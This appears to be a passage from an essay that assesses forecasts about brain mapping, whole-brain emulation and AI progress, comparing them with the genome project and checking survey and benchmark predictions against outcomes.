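Payne predicted in December 2024 that a whole mouse connectome could exist within five years. His organisation, E11 Bio, planned to map about ten times as much tissue each year and was looking for partners, so he had reason to name an early date. The genome centres managed a tenfold increase only once. The publicly funded plan, a $150 million American programme, is slower. Google Research is helping to map 2–3% of a mouse brain as part of it, and according to Schons the programme aims to have the infrastructure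 for a complete map by 2033.

David Markowitz, who once managed MICrONS, told Lab Manager that its results were comparable to the Human Genome Project. That comparison is premature if it refers to the work still to be done. By 1998 the sequencing centres needed only two to three times their existing capacity to finish on time, while mapping a mouse brain means repeating MICrONS about 500 times and checking the results. Mouse brain mapping is closer to where the genome project was in 1986, when people could list the steps but the existing methods were far too expensive. What remains is still mostly repetitive work, though, so a hundred-year forecast for the mouse would probably be wrong for the same reason as the one for the genome.

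### The step to a human brain

A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain and 2,400 times the volume. The largest piece of human brain that researchers have mapped in the same detail is a cubic millimetre, about a millionth of the whole, and they have fully proofread only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that images of an entire human brain would fill at least two zettabytes, or 2,000 times the storage needed for a mouse brain.

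Schons multiplies the expected cost of a mouse map by a thousand and gets about $100 billion for the first human map. That assumes nearly all the proofreading is already automated. Viren Jain, who leads Google's work on connectomes, told BetaNews (2024) that mapping a human brain "right now" might take billions of dollars and hundreds of years. He was describing the methods of 2024 and helping to develop better ones, so his remark resembles Gilbert's hundred-year estimate. If someone finishes a map in 2060, people may still quote Jain's remark as an absurdly pessimistic forecast.

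### Promises to simulate the human brain

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which only has to produce the same outputs as the original, from an emulation, which has to reproduce the causes of the behaviour at some chosen level of detail. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate that person's style well, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary doesn't mention, it would probably make something up. An emulation of the person's brain would have the memory, or lack it for the same reasons the person did.

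In July 2009 Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne, told a conference in Oxford that it was possible to build a human brain in a computer within ten years. He already led Blue Brain, a project to simulate pieces of rodent brain. In 2013 the European Union chose his larger proposal, the Human Brain Project, for one of its biggest research programmes, with a planned budget of about a billion euros over a decade.

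Hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter in 2014 criticising the project's aims and management, and in 2015 its board dissolved the executive committee that Markram led. The project ended in 2023 after spending about €600 million. It produced brain atlases, software and a shared research platform, but no working model of a human brain. Blue Brain's best-known result was a 2015 simulation of about 31,000 rat neurons.

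Markram's promise was too optimistic, and seeking money for the work gave him a reason to make it. More funding probably wouldn't have let him keep it. The genome teams knew how many DNA letters they had left to read, but nobody had a human wiring diagram or the recordings needed to set the properties of the model's neurons. A reviewer for the journal eLife has since called Blue Brain a "failed" mega-project whose history should be a lesson to anyone who thinks adding detail will automatically produce a working model.

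In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics processors. The simulation took about ten hours to cover about five minutes of brain time. The researchers estimated the wiring from an MRI scan, which can't show single neurons, and gave each neuron a fifth to a tenth as many connections as a real one has. The simulation reached the neuron count Markram had promised, five years late, but hardly anyone would accept it as the brain he promised.

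Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford University, had been more careful in their 2008 roadmap for whole-brain emulation. They thought that if modelling the electrical behaviour of neurons was enough, human emulations should be possible before the middle of the century, and emulations of small mammals one or two decades earlier. These dates relied heavily on the growth of computing power. A gaming computer can now run simple models of all of a fruit fly's neurons, so computing power is no longer the main obstacle for small brains. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* concludes that the main barrier is a lack of good experimental data.

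### The worm that nobody has emulated

The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their wiring since 1986. In 2011 David Dalrymple began a project to work out how each neuron affects the others by switching them on and off with light. He wrote that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem was still open in 2020. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* (2025) reports that he abandoned the project in 2012 and that the problem was still open in 2025. Another project, OpenWorm, has made little progress towards a scientific emulation in ten years because it lacks data.

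The worm is harder to study than its size suggests. Schons explains that it swings its head by nearly twice its width every second and twists its body into shapes that tracking software can't follow. The best recordings capture about half of its neurons when researchers hold it still, and less than a third when it moves freely. Each recording lasts only a few minutes. The wiring diagram can't fill the gaps either, because signals in real worms don't spread as the anatomy predicts.

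Around the time of Dalrymple's forecast, a commenter on LessWrong used the worm to estimate how long it would take to emulate a person. The worm had already taken over 25 years, and the commenter guessed that it would take ten more. They also guessed that a person needs a hundred times as much discovery, and that early success would attract ten times as many people. The estimate was therefore

(100/10) × (25 + 10) = 350 years.

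Another reader replied that the commenter must have been very surprised by the genome project, where about 90% of the real work was developing the right methods. The commenter answered that this was the point, because emulating a worm would be only about 1% of the work of developing the right methods for a person. The reader saw no good evidence for the 1% figure, and the commenter agreed that the evidence was weak. It included the facts that worms are transparent, are thin enough for chemicals to reach every cell, and learn very little.

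The genome reply was a good objection to the formula's linear extrapolation, but it didn't show that the answer was too high. The answer depends on the assumption that a person needs a hundred times as much discovery as a worm. Ten times as much would give 35 years, and a thousand times as much would give 3,500. A third participant thought the difficulty lay in how individual cells work, in which case people might emulate a human soon after the first worm. None of them knew what discoveries were missing, so they couldn't say how many there were. The estimate of ten more years for the worm, the only part anyone can check so far, was too optimistic.

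| Forecast | Goal | Date given | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | human emulation, if electrical detail is enough | before 2050 | not yet due |
| Markram, 2009 | human brain in a computer | 2019 | not reached |
| Dalrymple, 2011 | worm emulation | before 2020 | still open in 2025 |
| LessWrong commenter, about 2011 | worm emulation | about 2021 | still open in 2025 |
| LessWrong commenter, about 2011 | human emulation | after about 350 years | not yet due |

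Every forecast in the table that has come due was too optimistic. As with fusion power, though, a forecast can't be shown to be too pessimistic until someone reaches the goal.

### The virtual flies of 2026

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fruit fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the emulation covered over 125,000 neurons. Carboncopies, a group that promotes brain emulation, says Eon's chief executive seemed to confirm on social media that the company had uploaded a fly.

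Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. Eon says it combined published models of the fly's brain and body. Every 15 milliseconds, the program turns what the body touches or tastes into activity in the matching sensory neurons, updates the brain, and reads a few of the neurons that carry commands to the body, which work like a car's steering wheel and pedals. A separate controller, which learned to walk by imitating real flies, moves the legs. Signals from the eyes reach the brain but have little effect on what the fly does, and the model largely leaves out learning, hunger and hormones. Eon says the result doesn't prove that wiring alone is enough to recover everything a fly can do.

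The video also doesn't show how much the brain model contributes. To make this point, researchers at the University of Washington built *The digital sphinx*, which has the wiring of a worm and the body of a fly. They trained artificial neural networks to connect the two, and the creature walked convincingly, although worms have no legs. A system with the wrong brain can therefore behave realistically if enough of it has been trained to do so.

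The eLife reviewers agreed with the warning but thought the experiment needed better controls. One suggested shuffling the worm's connections to see whether the creature could still walk. Others pointed out that worms also move rhythmically, so their wiring may have provided a useful rhythm for walking. The comparison with Eon is also loose, because Eon chose the links between brain and body by hand and published too little for anyone to reproduce its fly.

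Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) provide the missing control for a fly in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*. They simulated 172,433 neurons from one fly's brain and nerve cord without training the network, and used fixed rules to connect it to a virtual body. Twenty simulated flies searched for 32 odour sources behind obstacles.

| Version | Share of odour sources reached |
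|---|---|
| Real wiring | 95% |
| Each neuron keeps its number of connections but gets different partners | 18% |
| Real wiring with the mushroom body, a centre for smell and learning, disabled | 11% |
| Random walk at the same speed | 7% |
| Recorded leg commands replayed with the senses off | 2% |

The large drop after rewiring is good evidence that the fly's particular connections matter, which the Eon video couldn't show. The preprint also reports that only seven of 15 known pathways fully passed tests that Minnick and colleagues had written down in advance. A signal that makes a fly jump, for example, didn't get through because it partly depends on electrical connections missing from the map. Any odour set off 68% of the cells in one part of the mushroom body, compared with 5–10% in a real fly. The researchers fixed this by weakening one type of connection to 15% of its original strength,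 which they could do only because others had measured the real response in living flies.

### When an emulation might arrive

Schons thinks an accurate emulation of a fruit fly or a young fish could arrive in three to eight years, given about $100 million. If that works, his optimistic estimate is that a mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He says the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer, and that both could cost ten times as much. His range for a human emulation therefore runs from the late 2040s to almost 2100. The early end is about the same as the date Sandberg and Bostrom forecast 18 years earlier.

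Extra effort could bring these dates forward, as it did for Apollo. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. But adding people can't easily make it possible to record a large living brain. Microscopes can follow about a million mouse neurons at once, measuring each about 20 times a second, for a total of 20 million measurements a second. Following all 70 million neurons in a mouse brain 200 times a second would take 14 billion measurements a second, or 700 times as many. Light doesn't travel far through brain tissue, and researchers can't fill a brain with electrodes without destroying it, so the steady doubling of recording capacity may stop well short of the goal.

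Mapping doesn't have this limit, because researchers can slice and photograph a dead brain for as long as they need. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose learning how structure determines activity in flies, fish and worms, where researchers can measure both, and using those rules to infer what the neurons in a larger brain do. Nobody knows whether such rules would carry over from a fish to a mouse. This part of the work needs an insight, so Schons's fifty-year range for a human emulation is reasonable. There isn't enough evidence to rule out an emulation this century or to promise one by 2045.

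### Kurzweil, Myers and the size of the recipe

The best-known argument about the genome and the brain concerns understanding the brain. Press reports of a talk by Ray Kurzweil said he expected people to reverse-engineer the brain by 2020. In August 2010, the biologist PZ Myers responded that Kurzweil didn't understand the brain. Kurzweil replied that his date was 2030, and gave the genome project as an example of how straight-line projections mislead people.

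Kurzweil also used the genome to argue that the brain is simpler than it looks. The genome's three billion letters take up about 800 million bytes, and he estimated that removing the repetition would leave 50 million. Since the genome contains the instructions for building a brain, he thought its size limited how complicated the brain's basic design could be.

Myers objected that nobody can work out what a brain will be like by reading the DNA, because the brain forms as proteins and cells interact. The neurologist Steven Novella added in The NESS's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) that a brain needs input from outside to develop. The visual cortex, for example, doesn't organise itself properly in an animal that never sees. Kurzweil had pointed out that parts of the brain repeat the same module about a billion times, but Novella replied that each copy has its own connections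 to the rest of the brain.

A list of the partners at the fly brain's 50 million synapses would take about 106 million bytes, because it takes about 17 bits to pick out one of 140,000 neurons. The fly's whole genome fits into about 45 million bytes. Kurzweil could answer that the wiring follows rules that would make the list much shorter, and Novella could answer that some of the information comes from outside the genome. Both are probably true to some extent.

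Even if Kurzweil was right about the size, short genetic instructions can produce something very hard to understand. Biologists have had nearly all of the human genome sequence since 2003, and they still can't use it to explain how a person remembers a face. Forecasters therefore can't use the number of bytes to estimate how many years people will need to understand the brain.

### The complexity brake

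In 2011, Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft and founded a brain research institute, made a more general argument with the computer scientist Mark Greaves. They thought that the closer scientists look at a natural system, the more special cases and new theories they need to explain it. Allen and Greaves called this the complexity brake. In their view, better instruments might produce data exponentially faster, but understanding would still depend on insights that arrive irregularly.

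Kurzweil answered that Allen was showing "scientist's pessimism". He thought researchers were so absorbed in the next difficulty that they couldn't imagine what the field would look like after many generations of better tools. He also repeated his argument about the size of the genome. Clarke had said much the same about experts who know too much. Like Clarke's argument, Kurzweil's may explain after the fact why a forecast was wrong, but it can't show that Allen's forecast is wrong.

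Novella agreed with Kurzweil that some technologies improve exponentially and that the genome project was a good example. But he thought this was only because the work was uniform, with the last 10% of the letters as hard to read as the first 10%. In other fields, he argued, each step is harder than the last. As an illustration, he suggested that each 1% improvement might be ten times as difficult as the one before.

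Suppose each further 1% of understanding really is ten times as hard as the last, and that research tools double in power every year. The tools take about 3.3 years to become ten times as powerful, so each further 1% takes another 3.3 years. Understanding then grows linearly even though the tools improve exponentially, and going from 50% to 100% takes about 165 years. If each step is only twice as hard as the last, the same progress takes 50 years. The forecast depends on how quickly the difficulty grows, which nobody has measured for the brain. It also isn't clear what it would mean to understand 50% of a brain.

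Novella was wrong that sequencing was uniform, since the project's planners had left the hardest regions out of the goal. But this makes his objection stronger, because anyone who wants to explain how the brain works can't leave out the difficult parts, which may be the ones that need explaining.

His 2010 example of a technology with diminishing returns, speech recognition, now looks less convincing. Its accuracy had almost stopped improving, but within a few years researchers cut its error rates sharply by using deep neural networks. A field can therefore seem stuck until somebody finds a better method. This supports Allen and Greaves's view that insights come irregularly, but it gives no reason to think the next one is far away. The genome comparison can't show which side is right about understanding the brain, and Novella declined to guess a date for it.

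Kurzweil predicted that people would understand the brain's "basic functions" by 2030, which is about three years away. Novella noted that this was vague enough for someone to claim at any point that it had come true. The prediction would be testable if it specified what a theory of the brain has to predict, as Minnick and colleagues did for their 15 pathways before they ran the model.

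## Forecasts about artificial intelligence

Kurzweil's forecast about the brain is hard to score because nobody agreed on a test. Many AI forecasts are easier to score because they predict a measurable result, such as a program beating a Go champion or reaching a certain mark on an exam. In recent years, programs have mostly passed particular tests sooner than forecasters expected. The clearest optimistic errors were forecasts of human-level machines made in the field's early decades, and forecasts of how soon AI would be useful in everyday work.

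### Simon, Minsky and the caution that followed

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Muehlhauser (2016) checked the original texts of this and many other early predictions and found that optimism was highest from 1956 to about 1973. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, another founder, expected people to have substantially solved the problem of artificial intelligence "within a generation". The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that a machine would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, sixteen years later than his first date.

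Some of these researchers believed that a machine able to play great chess would have the core of human intelligence. They thought learning how people think would take only a few years. Engineers eventually beat the world champion with fast machines that searched huge numbers of moves, but this taught them little about how to build a program that could hold a conversation.

Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do" within twenty years. Muehlhauser doubts that he meant human-level AI, because Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment. This is only a partial defence, because comparative advantage determines which jobs are worth giving to a machine, and Simon still said that machines would be technically able to do all of them.

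A much-quoted 1970 article in Life magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine would have average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it. The reporter made enough other mistakes, including getting Alan Turing's first name wrong, that the quotation shouldn't be counted as a failed forecast.

The earliest survey that Muehlhauser found, from 1972, suggests that the famous optimists weren't typical. Of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years. Few people would say that such a computer existed by 2022, so nearly six in ten were too optimistic, but the largest group has not yet been shown to be wrong.

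By the mid-1970s most researchers had seen how hard the problem was, and few talked about human-level AI as something they might see soon. John McCarthy, who had founded Stanford's AI project, said in 1977 that it would take five to 500 years. He thought the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. A range that wide will probably prove right, but it's of little use for planning. When companies started making money from narrow "expert systems" in the early 1980s, some older researchers warned younger colleagues against claiming too much. The embarrassment may have made later researchers reluctant to name early dates, though nobody has measured this.

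### Twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala studied a database of 257 AI predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI or something close to it. These dates often differed by fifty years. About a third were 16 to 25 years after the prediction, which is soon enough to sound important even though the forecaster may have retired before anyone can check. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the popular idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check gave a date within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

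Armstrong and Sotala (2012) also reported, mistakenly, that experts and non-experts gave much the same dates, and many people have cited this as proof that expertise is worthless in forecasting AI. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that they had misread a column in their spreadsheet. They thought it recorded whether the forecaster was an expert, but it recorded whether the prediction rested on expert authority rather than on a model or an argument. Their analysis therefore counted five people, including Kurzweil and Good, as both experts and non-experts. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and pointed out that Grace could find the error only because the data were public.

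Armstrong then compared the groups again:

| Group | Predictions 10 to 25 years ahead | Predictions more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups are small, but they do look different. We can't tell from this which group is more accurate. Someone who thinks general AI is a century away is unlikely to spend a career on it, so the people who work on it tend to expect it soon.

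Armstrong and Sotala had another reason to distrust all these dates. People get good at judgments when they quickly find out whether they were right, but a person who predicts human-level AI in twenty years gets no such feedback. Forecasts about narrower goals can at least be checked sooner.

### Go, mathematics and the olympiad

In 2007 Feng-Hsiung Hsu, who had led the engineering of the chess computer Deep Blue, thought a machine would beat the best Go players in about ten years. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, also guessed "maybe ten years", adding that he didn't like to make predictions. In January 2016 *AlphaGo* (Silver and Hassabis, 2016) announced a program from Google's DeepMind that had beaten a professional 5–0. In March the program beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world.

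Hsu and Coulom had forecast the same number of years, but Hsu was right to within about a year and Coulom was about eight years too pessimistic. According to Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time*, many people had expected champions to keep beating programs for at least another ten years. Like Coulom, David Fotland had written a Go program and knew in detail why existing programs lost, and he called the leap "completely unexpected and unprecedented".

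The surprise was bigger in mathematics. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, paid forecasters to predict how well the best program would do on MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions. They predicted a score of 12.7% by June 2022, but a Google model scored 50.3%.

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, ran a larger test in 2022, asking 169 superforecasters and specialists for probabilities on many subjects. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with the first results. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, and QuALITY tests whether a program understands long passages of text.

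| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Specialists' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters' numbers imply at most a 2.3% chance of all four events happening, because that chance can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one. If the events were independent, the chance would be about 1 in 32,000, but better language models helped with all of them. In 2025 the programs still failed the hardest of the olympiad's six problems. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that several systems got perfect scores a year later.

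The same people were too optimistic about green technology. The specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be capturing from the air, the specialists by more. So the specialists seem to have expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Across all 38 questions that had come due, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither group's individual forecasters beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

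### What AI researchers expected

Katja Grace has also run the longest series of surveys of AI researchers, through her organisation AI Impacts. In 2016 she asked 352 of them when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a school essay. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* graded their answers in 2023 and found that six milestones had come earlier than the median forecast and six later, which is a very good result.

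Grace repeated the survey in 2022. By June 2023, nine milestones had come earlier than forecast. None could yet have come later than forecast, because all the median dates in the 2022 survey were in 2024 or later. However, respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening by then, and about three such surprises would be normal among 32 milestones. ChatGPT could do five of the nine three months after the survey, although respondents had expected them to take four to ten years. Respondents also expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although a program had already beaten a former champion in 2019.

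Alexander suspects that people choose a number of years that sounds right for a problem of that difficulty, regardless of when they are asked. In 2016 researchers expected AI to write a good school essay in 2023, which was exactly right, but in 2022 they expected it in 2025. Across the 32 milestones, the median forecast date moved three years later in the six years between surveys. Hsu's and Coulom's forecasts also fit this explanation, since "ten years" was a good estimate in 2007 but a bad one in 2014.

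AI Impacts has also asked when there will be an even chance that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people and, separately, when all occupations could be fully automated. In 2023 it ran a third survey, of 2,778 researchers. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) says almost all the questions were the same as before, so the answers can be compared.

| Survey taken in | Every task | All occupations |
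|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

AI Impacts published the fourth round in September 2026, when the answers were already well over 18 months old. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says that nearly 20,000 invitations were sent and 1,580 researchers were included in the analysis. People at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because AI Impacts drew its list from conferences and a journal where those companies now publish less.

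The two columns should be close, because machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can do every job. Yet in the latest survey, researchers put the date for automating all jobs 56 years after the date for all tasks, and in 2016 the gap was 77 years. One possible reason is that the question about all occupations comes after questions about particular ones, so respondents may be thinking of the hardest jobs to automate. Changing the question moves the answer about three times as much as eight years of AI progress did.

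Even a small change in a question's wording can change the forecast. In 2016, researchers were asked for the year by which a certain advance in image recognition had a 50% chance of happening, and they said 2020. When asked instead for the probability that it would happen by 2026, they also said 50%.

The dates for "every task" have moved earlier three times in a row, by a total of 19 years. If forecasters use all the evidence they have, their next revision should be about as likely to move the date later as earlier, so a steady drift suggests that the older forecasts were too late. But three revisions are few, the largest came after ChatGPT's release, and nobody can check any of these dates yet. Good's dates moved later just as fast in the 1960s.

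A forecast based on computing power also changed. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy estimated when somebody would be willing to pay for enough computing to train a system comparable to a human brain. Her median date for AI that could do everything as well as people was 2052. Two years later she moved it to 2040, partly because language models had impressed her more than she expected. Her model made her assumptions explicit, but it still relied heavily on judgment.

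### The expert panel in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the panel mostly forecast far slower progress than the heads of AI companies warn of. About half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement among them, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

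Some of the panel's forecasts have already proved too pessimistic. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best program would solve 14% of the hardest problems on the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

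The test supports a somewhat weaker conclusion. GPT-5.2 scored 33% on an earlier set of only 15 hard problems, which means it solved five, where the forecast implied about two. A program able to solve 14% of such problems would get at least five out of fifteen right about 5% of the time, and companies test many programs. One reader noted that earlier models had solved three of the fifteen between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two. Even so, the institute will count the 33%, and GPT-5.2 reached the experts' figure for 2030 about five years early.

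The panel also forecast a measure from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR's 80% time horizon is the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The best model's horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. Experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

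That had already exceeded the public's forecast, and the other two will be too low if the horizon grows by another half hour before January. The experts' answers also seem inconsistent. They expected the horizon to grow from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December, which means doubling about every seven months. At that pace it would reach eight hours in autumn 2027, but when asked directly for that date, the median expert said 2030 and the superforecasters said 2028. Perhaps the experts expected a sharp slowdown, but they may just have answered each question separately. The date may also become hard to check, because METR said in May that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, even on the easier standard of succeeding half the time.

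The panel's dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks, are much later. The definition used here is demanding, since the system must beat nine in ten professionals at nearly all the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they do, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance of it happening before 2039. Superforecasters put the date at 2047.

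A poll that defined AGI more loosely produced very different answers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian report, describes an October 2026 survey of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews. The survey defined AGI as a system that could handle a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% said AGI already existed, and another 44% expected it within five years. The difference may partly reflect who answered, but the definition probably matters more.

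The panel has also had trouble with definitions. According to a discussion under Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its first report after readers noticed that the institute had misinterpreted a question. The question asked panelists to predict how the panel would later judge events, not how likely they thought the events were. Similarly, the 2050 date is a forecast of when a majority will agree.

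### Where forecasters expected too much

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research during 2027. The group has since checked the scenario's measurable predictions and found that progress was about 65% as fast as forecast. A later check gave about 75%. At those rates, an event that the scenario places 24 months after publication would happen about 37 or 32 months after it.

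The group's dates have since moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. By August the group's dates were slightly earlier still, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The scenario overestimated the pace of progress in its first year, but its main prediction isn't due yet.

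Forecasts on the website Metaculus have also changed direction. Its users' date for "weakly general AI", a program that can pass a Turing test and the SAT and play video games, started at 2055. It fell to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, rose again, then dropped sharply in the spring of 2022. By early 2024 it was around 2026. In July 2026 it was August 2028, still about two years away. The delay may reflect the test more than AI's abilities. One of the site's top forecasters told other users that he worried less about whether AI could do these things than about whether any single system would take all the tests.

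Carmakers also gave dates for self-driving cars. In 2016 Ford said it would have fully autonomous cars in a ride-hailing service by 2021, and Elon Musk said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. Neither happened on time, and Ford closed its self-driving venture in 2022. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in 2020. A prediction of driverless taxis somewhere by 2020 would therefore have been right, even though people still can't buy a car without a steering wheel.

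Both companies had reason to name early dates, but developers with no such reason were also too optimistic in a 2025 trial by METR. METR gave 16 experienced developers 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it. Economists and AI researchers had predicted a reduction of nearly 40%. Even after finishing, the developers thought AI had cut their time by 20%.

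METR began a follow-up later that year with newer tools. Developers from the first trial now seemed to take 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, although neither result was clearly different from zero. METR thought these savings were probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to take part if they had to do half their tasks without AI. The original forecast of a 24% saving may therefore have been wrong only about the timing.

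State of AI Report (2026), an investor's annual review, graded 59 of its own one-year predictions from 2018 to 2024 as 31 hits, 8 partial hits and 20 misses. Most of the predictions were that some unusual event would happen, so this record, like the list of military predictions for 2020, is almost no use for detecting pessimism.

### Why a program can pass the test and not do the job

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with checkable answers. Engineers can practise on similar questions, run the program many times and see at once whether a change helped. But most jobs include tasks that nobody has written down, and the results may not be clear for months. *Hurtling through 2026*, for example, listed solving the hardest problem at that year's olympiad as possible for AI in 2026, and AI had done it by the summer. AI had not met another goal on the list, which was to turn a one-paragraph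 request into an original game that the author would enjoy for at least ten hours.

Long tasks also require greater reliability. If a program gets each step right with probability p and can't correct its mistakes, it completes n steps with probability

pⁿ.

An AI system that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes a ten-step task 90% of the time but a hundred-step task only 37%. METR's figures show a similar drop. The Mythos preview could do tasks of at least 16 hours half the time, but it reached 80% success only on tasks of up to about three hours. A company that needs the work to be right 99 times in 100 would have to give the model much shorter tasks.

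Even perfect help with one part of a job leaves the rest. If AI makes a share s of the work k times as fast, the whole job gets faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − s + s/k).

If a programmer spends 40% of the week writing code and AI makes that four times as fast, the whole week's work goes about 1.4 times as fast. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the work would go less than 1.7 times as fast, because meetings, planning and checking would take as long as before. A forecaster could therefore predict AI's coding score perfectly and still greatly overestimate how much a business would gain from it.

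Then people have to adopt the technology. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander forecasts separately when AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and when it will actually do half of that work. He gives a 50% chance that AI reaches the first point by 2034, and a 50% chance that the gap between the two will be less than ten years. He notes that personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable in most jobs to being used in most of them, and he thinks AI is spreading faster so far.

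People can also disagree about whether a program has passed a test. The statistician Nate Silver predicted that AI would need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, found superforecasters still modestly ahead. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several models had become statistically indistinguishable from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the institute was comparing new models with human forecasts from 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is reasonable. If the institute is right, Silver was about a decade too pessimistic, but the question is still open if only a live contest counts.

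### Whether AI research is speeding itself up

Several of the earliest dates depend on AI helping to build better AI. Good wrote in 1959 that once people have a good enough machine, they can use it to design a better one, and progress "explodes". If this process has begun, forecasts that extrapolate from past trends will be too pessimistic.

METR's time horizons are consistent with it. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that the length of tasks models could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. A later correction lowered some of the recent values by up to 20%. But the faster trend doesn't establish the cause, because companies were also spending far more on computers over the same period. A trend driven only by that spending would look the same until the money ran short.

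In the Cybernews poll of researchers, 26% said AI could already improve itself with little human help, 21% expected this within two years, and 35% thought it would take three to 25 years. About half also thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough. If they're right, doing today's kind of research faster might not be enough to reach it.

AI could supply far more research talent than companies have computers for, and nobody has seen what happens then. Alexander calls this one of the largest gaps in his own forecast. If half the time in a research project is spent waiting for experiments to run, even infinitely fast AI researchers would only double the pace. But they might also shorten the wait by choosing better experiments or finding ways to learn the same thing with less computing.

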